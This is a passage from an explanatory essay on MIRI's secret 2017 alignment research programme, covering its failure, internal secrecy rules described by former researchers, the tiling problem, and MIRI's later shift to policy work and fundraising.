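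When Open Philanthropy awarded its grant in February 2020, a funder could have checked only two of these, the hiring forecasts and the missing tiling paper. Slow hiring was weak evidence of whether the research was any good. The missing paper was a slightly worse sign, because the tiling result was the only specific achievement Soares had mentioned when describing the new research.

The most useful evidence was Soares's remark in December 2019 that he had "previously expected to have more exciting results sooner". He knew the research better than almost anyone, and he admitted this while MIRI was trying to raise $1 million. Shlegeris's comment about barking up the wrong tree was more striking, but it concerned a risk MIRI was taking, not how the work was going.

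Even so, Soares's remark was not enough to predict that he would give up within a year. He had also written that progress was steady and that better results were coming, and researchers in successful fields often progress more slowly than they hoped. A donor could reasonably have lowered their estimate of the programme a little and asked which results Soares expected, and by when. MIRI had given supporters no milestones in 2018, "reasonably soon" did not specify a date, and Soares had said that gaps of several years were common, so donors could not clearly have counted another year without results against the programme.

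A large funder could have asked MIRI privately what results it expected and by when. Open Philanthropy has not said whether it asked. Most individual donors had to wait for MIRI's next yearly review, in which Soares announced that the project had largely failed.

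## What has come out since 2020

Soares's December 2020 statement is still the fullest public account of how the 2017 programme ended. When Malo Bourgon, by then MIRI's chief executive, reviewed the organisation's history in January 2024, he repeated Soares's words about the failure and added no technical detail. MIRI does not appear to have published the programme's code, its proposed alternative to gradient descent or the results of its experiments. It also does not seem to have said which of Soares's three possible explanations for the failure was right.

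### What happened to the research

Bourgon disclosed in his review that some of the work continued after the announcement. MIRI gave the 2017 programme "smaller-scale support" in 2021 and 2022, alongside agent foundations and other research. He did not say who was still working on the programme or when they stopped.

Rob Bensinger gave a little more detail in online comments in 2022. He wrote that Soares and Yudkowsky felt their past research had failed, though he understood this to mean that it was producing results too slowly, not that it had produced none. Soares's statement had left open which of these he meant. However, Bensinger was describing MIRI's research in general and named no result from the 2017 programme, and neither man had checked what he wrote.

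In November 2018, Soares promised a paper on the original version of the tiling problem, and there is no sign that MIRI released it. The problem concerns an agent that acts only when it has proved that the action is safe. Suppose it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and reasons from the same axioms. The agent can't know in advance what the successor will prove, so it needs to prove that whatever these axioms prove is true. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, rules out such a proof. It states that if a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", the system can already prove the statement. A system that could prove this for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including false ones. As a result, the agent can't justify trusting even an exact copy of itself.

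Other researchers have since published work on tiling. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results for agents that use probabilities to choose the action with the best expected outcome. Such an agent can trust a successor without a proof, so it avoids the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem. The paper credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing this in 2013, though he did not show that such agents would preserve their own properties. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski wrote that an existing tiling result for agents based on logical induction was limited, and that he hoped to improve on it. Soares's solution may still have been correct, since it dealt with the older version of the problem. But if he never released it, nobody working on tiling outside MIRI could check it or build on it.

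MIRI did release one old document in 2022, a draft Yudkowsky had written in 2017 about what an organisation would need before anyone could trust it to build AGI, such as tight control over its research and a commitment to the common good. Bensinger explained that some staff had wanted to publish it for years but had never managed a revision they were happy with. They eventually posted it almost unedited, with reminders of its date. The draft was about strategy and does not describe the technical programme. Even so, it took five years to appear, and the records of a failed research project would take much more work to explain to outsiders.

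### Secrecy between colleagues

Jessica Taylor worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, and MIRI lists her as a co-author of *Logical Induction*. Her October 2021 LessWrong post, *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, describes, among other things, what secrecy was like for a researcher who was not part of the secret work. She left before MIRI adopted its general secrecy policy in November 2018, so her account covers only the earlier arrangement for the 2017 programme.

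Taylor wrote that MIRI became very secretive in 2017, when its leaders came to expect AGI sooner. Many of her colleagues were working on secret projects, and she learned almost nothing about them. She and other researchers were told not even to ask one another what they were working on, because someone on a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. Instead, they were supposed to describe their work to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch.

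In the discussion that followed, Taylor argued that this rule protected very little. It hid only who was working on a secret project, and nobody could work out an AI technique from that. MIRI could have let people say that they had a secret project without saying which one. Because the rule served its stated purpose so badly, she suspected that it had another, such as controlling people by isolating them. Someone could also write a bad rule in a hurry, so her argument against the rule is stronger than her guess about the motive.

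Some readers defended secrecy among colleagues. One pointed out that armies and intelligence agencies share secrets only with people who need them, since even trustworthy people make mistakes and a leak does less damage if each person knows little. Another suggested that an organisation should make such rules early, because it may be too late once somebody has discovered something dangerous. A third had the impression that many researchers preferred to say nothing because this was easier than working out what they were allowed to say. Taylor replied that the rule had been compulsory.

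The military comparison fits building a known design better than it fits exploratory research. Engineers with a known design can each make one part from a specification. In exploratory research, nobody knows in advance which ideas belong together, and people often find out by talking to someone working on an apparently different problem. Under the rule Taylor described, an executive had to notice these connections for everybody else. One reader thought alignment researchers were giving up an advantage they badly needed if they could not talk freely to one another. Another doubted that MIRI could get ahead of DeepMind this way.

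Taylor's account is consistent with MIRI's claim that closed rooms help the people inside them to think. But colleagues outside the room could lose the ordinary conversations that help research. MIRI's report on the closed retreats came from attendees, so it could not have measured this loss. MIRI may have relaxed the rule after Taylor left. The 2018 announcement covered what would leave the organisation, not what colleagues could ask each other.

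According to Taylor, the caution also extended beyond technical ideas. She wanted to write a blog post estimating when AI would reach human level, but was discouraged on the ground that serious public discussion of the question would bring AGI closer. She thought AGI was further off than MIRI's leaders did, and wrote that people put a lot of effort into changing her mind. MIRI's estimate later helped end the 2017 programme. If staff were reluctant to debate that estimate in public, outsiders had less chance to correct it.

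Soares replied that he believed Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered but had misunderstood some of her conversations with him. His examples did not concern the rule about asking colleagues.

Taylor also wrote that she did not believe MIRI's private research was as good as its earlier public research, though she acknowledged that disillusionment might have made her exaggerate the change. She knew many of the researchers well, but by her own account she knew almost nothing about the projects, so she was not much better informed than a donor about the quality of the work.

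### A closed team in 2022 and 2023

*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) discusses a closed project by a team that MIRI hosted after scaling back its 2017 programme. Kwa was on the team. The other two are LessWrong users who asked him questions, and several of his teammates joined the discussion later. Kwa worked on the project from September 2022 to September 2023, quarter-time for the second half. The team grew from three people to six. Soares mentored the team and talked with them for about four hours a day in one week out of every six.

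The team first studied what Soares calls the sharp left turn, the possibility that an AI system's abilities will suddenly extend far beyond its training while its alignment does not. It then turned to the more basic question of how an ideal goal-directed mind would think. For most of the year, the team took up problems and dropped each one after a few days or months, when it realised that the problem was intractable or irrelevant.

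Soares did not tell the team most of his technical ideas because he thought they were close to capabilities insights. According to Kwa, Soares believed that people with a good enough research team could do the work without his ideas, and that the chance of success was too low to justify the risk of sharing them. The team could share its own ideas as it saw fit, but understood that it needed Soares's approval to share anything from him.

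In practice the two kinds of idea were hard to separate. The point of the project was to absorb Soares's way of thinking, so almost any idea the team had might owe something to him. Before sharing an idea with an outsider, the members would have had to discuss at length which other ideas it came from. Kwa said that this strongly discouraged them from sharing anything. A commenter on the Alignment Forum similarly warned people looking for jobs in the field that someone who accepts the wrong secret may find it too much effort to talk to outsiders at all, for fear of letting it slip.

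Towards the end of Kwa's time on the team, they talked to Buck Shlegeris, who had left MIRI for Redwood Research, another alignment organisation. Shlegeris pointed out many problems with the research and with the team's reasons for thinking it would help. Kwa said he would have left earlier if he had heard them sooner. In 2019 Shlegeris had thought the loss of outside criticism was a risk worth taking, but in this case one earlier conversation with a well-informed outsider could have saved Kwa months.

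Kwa's teammates did not all share his view. Jeremy Gillen, who joined in May 2023, thought the restrictions were basically reasonable. He had learned more in his months on the team than in any other part of his life, though he agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment. Vivek Hebbar was still pursuing a research direction that he said he would not have found without Soares. Peter Barnett was disappointed by the results, but thought he had learned a way of looking at alignment that nobody could get from MIRI's public writing alone.

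They also had other explanations for the lack of progress. Nobody on the team had much research experience. Barnett thought they had lost months on ideas that Soares did not find promising, and Gillen estimated that trouble communicating with Soares had made the project take about twice as long. Kwa thought it more likely than not that access to all of Soares's ideas would have helped. Kwa's account supports the claim that secrecy slowed the team down, but not that secrecy was the main reason it failed.

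Part of the trouble was a misunderstanding. Soares later wrote that his confidentiality agreement was with Hebbar, and that the others were supposed to rely on Hebbar's judgement and did not need Soares's permission. He had tried to tell the whole team this, but accepted that the message might not have got through. Vague rules can keep more private than their author intended, because people who are unsure of the limits tend to be cautious.

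#### How likely was the harm?

In 2018, MIRI gave no estimate of how likely its ideas were to speed up AI. One member of the 2022 team later offered very rough numbers for the team's own work. In this estimate, the chance of harm was the probability that Soares's way of thinking was useful for building more powerful AI, multiplied by the probability that it would spread to people who would use it that way. The researcher put the second probability at 15% if the team was careful and 50% if it talked to many people without publishing.

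| | Chance that the ideas would be useful | Chance of harm if the team was careful | Chance of harm if it talked widely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate while the researcher had more confidence in the methods | 45% | about 7% | about 23% |
| Estimate after a year's work | 15% | about 2% | about 8% |

The team had worried that it had only a small chance of a major success, while sharing its ideas would risk speeding up AI whether or not the team succeeded. With a hypothetical 2% chance of success and an 8% chance of equally large harm, talking widely would do more harm than good. If the chance of harm were 0.8% instead, it would be worth the risk. The decision therefore depended on telling a 10% chance from a 1% chance, which the researcher admitted is hard to do in such matters.

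These numbers may also be a reason for a group to become more open when its work goes badly, because each disappointing month is evidence that its ideas are less powerful and therefore less dangerous. Kwa argued similarly that the team was unlikely to make a breakthrough all at once, so it could have worked in public until its results became impressive and then gone private. Under its 2018 policy, MIRI instead started in private and left publication for later. Kwa's suggestion would be safer for research that advances in small steps than for research where one idea can lead to a sudden breakthrough, which is the kind MIRI hoped to do.

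Soares replied in the same discussion that he thought some of his ideas might speed up AI, but that this was very different from being confident that any of them worked. He added that most ideas don't. His reason for caution is consistent, but it also means donors should not assume that a researcher who keeps an idea secret thinks it is likely to succeed.

#### Deconfusion from the inside

The team's account also describes Soares's approach to deconfusion more clearly than MIRI did in 2018. According to Kwa, the researcher looks for two conflicting intuitions, one suggesting that something is possible and the other that it is impossible, then works through concrete cases and tries to prove theorems until the conflict disappears.

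In one of the team's exercises, about free will, a man called Asher drives past a cliff on his way to work and feels that he could have swerved over the edge. But if the laws of physics fix everything that happens, he could not have. Kwa thought this was just a confusion about the word "could". He never learned how to find conflicts worth resolving, and when teammates told him theirs, he found them either silly or impossible to follow. If people on the same small team could not agree on what was worth being confused about, a donor could hardly have judged it from outside.

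Gillen gave an example that went better. He wanted a simple model of an agent that could improve its beliefs without changing what its goal meant. He started with a Bayes net, a diagram showing how the probability of each variable depends on others. The agent could replace one part of the net with a more detailed version without changing the rest, including the part that described its goal. Barnett then noticed that this agent could not plan to gather evidence. To fix that, they had to let the agent predict its own future planning, which led them to the old agent foundations problem of how an agent can trust its later self. Gillen came away with more respect for that research and for logical induction, but said he had found nothing new to other people.

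Kwa compared his team with researchers at CHAI who had studied how to infer people's wishes from their behaviour. They too had started from a conflict, since theorems implied that behaviour alone isn't enough to do this, yet people do it all the time. The CHAI researchers soon moved on to ordinary theory and experiments, but Kwa's team never reached that stage. He guessed that CHAI's problem had been simpler, and noted that its research had not led anywhere in the end either.

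None of this describes the 2017 programme, which had different researchers and involved far more programming. But the two projects shared a leader and an aim, and in both the researchers felt they were learning but had little to show anyone else. Two people have also given second-hand evidence about MIRI's earlier projects. The user Bird Concept had heard former employees complain that they had to build one piece of something without knowing what it was for, and Kwa had heard similar complaints. If this happened in the 2017 programme, it would have been a serious handicap, because according to Shlegeris its engineers needed to understand the whole project.

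### From looking for plans to arguing in public

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a new approach and did not find one. It talked with other researchers about alignment and helped set up a shared office for Redwood Research and similar groups. It also started a public project to collect interactive stories annotated with the reasoning behind them, as training material for language models. The 2017 programme, by contrast, had tried to avoid that kind of machine learning altogether.

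In late 2021 MIRI also began to publish long discussions between its staff and researchers who disagreed with them. The last, between Shah and Yudkowsky, includes comments from Soares, Bensinger, the AI researcher Richard Ngo and Jaan Tallinn. Readers could now follow in detail why Yudkowsky thought most alignment research would fail. Kwa thought the discussions left many of the disagreements unresolved, and one of his hopes in joining the 2022 team was to help explain Soares's views better.

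In 2018 MIRI wrote less partly because writing took time away from research. By 2022 that reason mostly no longer applied, because Soares and Yudkowsky had no project they wanted to concentrate on. Bensinger added that MIRI was less sure of the best way forward and now thought success more likely if many people discussed the problem candidly.

When someone asked that year what MIRI's plan for solving alignment was, Bensinger replied that it didn't have one. He said MIRI would try to get funding for ideas with "a tiny scrap of hope", whether or not the work took place there, and would devote the whole organisation to ideas with a significant amount of hope. By 2022 nothing offered that much hope, though he thought the 2017 research might still have a scrap. MIRI was thus willing to help fund outside research that it considered unlikely to work, as its own donors had done.

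MIRI changed direction again in 2023. Its first priority was now to persuade governments to agree internationally to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Its second was to explain the danger to a wide audience, and research came third. In his January 2024 review, Bourgon attributed the change to MIRI's having become even less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and to the public's having taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they had anticipated. An article by Yudkowsky in *Time* magazine had drawn a large readership, and the US Senate majority leader had opened a Senate forum by asking guests how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday.

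The failure of the 2017 programme helped make this change possible, since MIRI would presumably have continued a programme it still believed in. But more than two years separated the two decisions, and most of what Bourgon described happened outside MIRI. A programme that had been too slow in 2020 would have looked even slower by the autumn of 2023, when most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll on when AGI would arrive. The median estimate was nine years away and the average 14.6, with one outlier at 52.

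Soares and Yudkowsky had also come to believe that people should find ways to make humans more intelligent before trying to align advanced AI. In 2018, Soares had thought that a few more good engineers might make the difference. In a note to Bourgon's review, one MIRI colleague disagreed with the new priorities and argued that MIRI was still best at research, especially research that could help regulators set safety standards.

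Readers of the review mostly welcomed the change, and some praised MIRI's humility in making it. One reader asked how confident Bourgon was that a research organisation could succeed in politics. Another expected MIRI to have little political influence and to discourage people from technical work that might have solved the problem.

MIRI has continued on this course. It parted ways with its agent foundations team in 2024. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that argues for an international halt.

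MIRI appears never to have formally ended its policy of keeping results private by default. In 2023 a reader of the Effective Altruism Forum still described it as in force, and Kwa's team worked under restrictions until that September. Bourgon wrote in 2024 that MIRI wanted to communicate better about its research results, but did not mention the policy. The policy has mattered less as MIRI has moved to work that people must read for it to be useful, such as a book and a proposed treaty.

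### Donations after 2020

In May 2021, five months after announcing that the 2017 programme had failed, MIRI reported the largest donation in its history, a gift of cryptocurrency that it sold for about $15.6 million. The anonymous donor had given about $1 million in 2017. MIRI could spend up to $2.5 million of the new gift each year from 2021 to 2024, and the rest from 2025. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, gave Ether worth about $4.4 million in the same month. The two gifts totalled about $20 million, more than all the contributions MIRI had received from 2018 to 2020.

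Cryptocurrency prices had risen enormously over the previous year, so people who already supported MIRI had much more to give. The anonymous donor's money was also spread over several years in which MIRI did not yet know what it would be working on. The gifts therefore look more like support for the organisation and its staff than support for any one programme or a verdict on the private research. They do show that the research's failure had not put off two of MIRI's wealthiest supporters.

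Open Philanthropy does not appear to have made another general support grant to MIRI after the two-year award of February 2020. It may have been disappointed by the 2017 programme or by MIRI's lack of a new plan. It also had less reason to give after May 2021, because MIRI then had enough money for several years' work and more would have made little difference. Without a statement from Open Philanthropy, outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered.

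MIRI's reserves were so large that it did not need to make a public appeal until 2025. It then sought $6 million, and a grant through the Survival and Flourishing Fund matched the first $1.6 million. The money was for public communication and work on AI policy. Donors could read most of this work before deciding whether to give.
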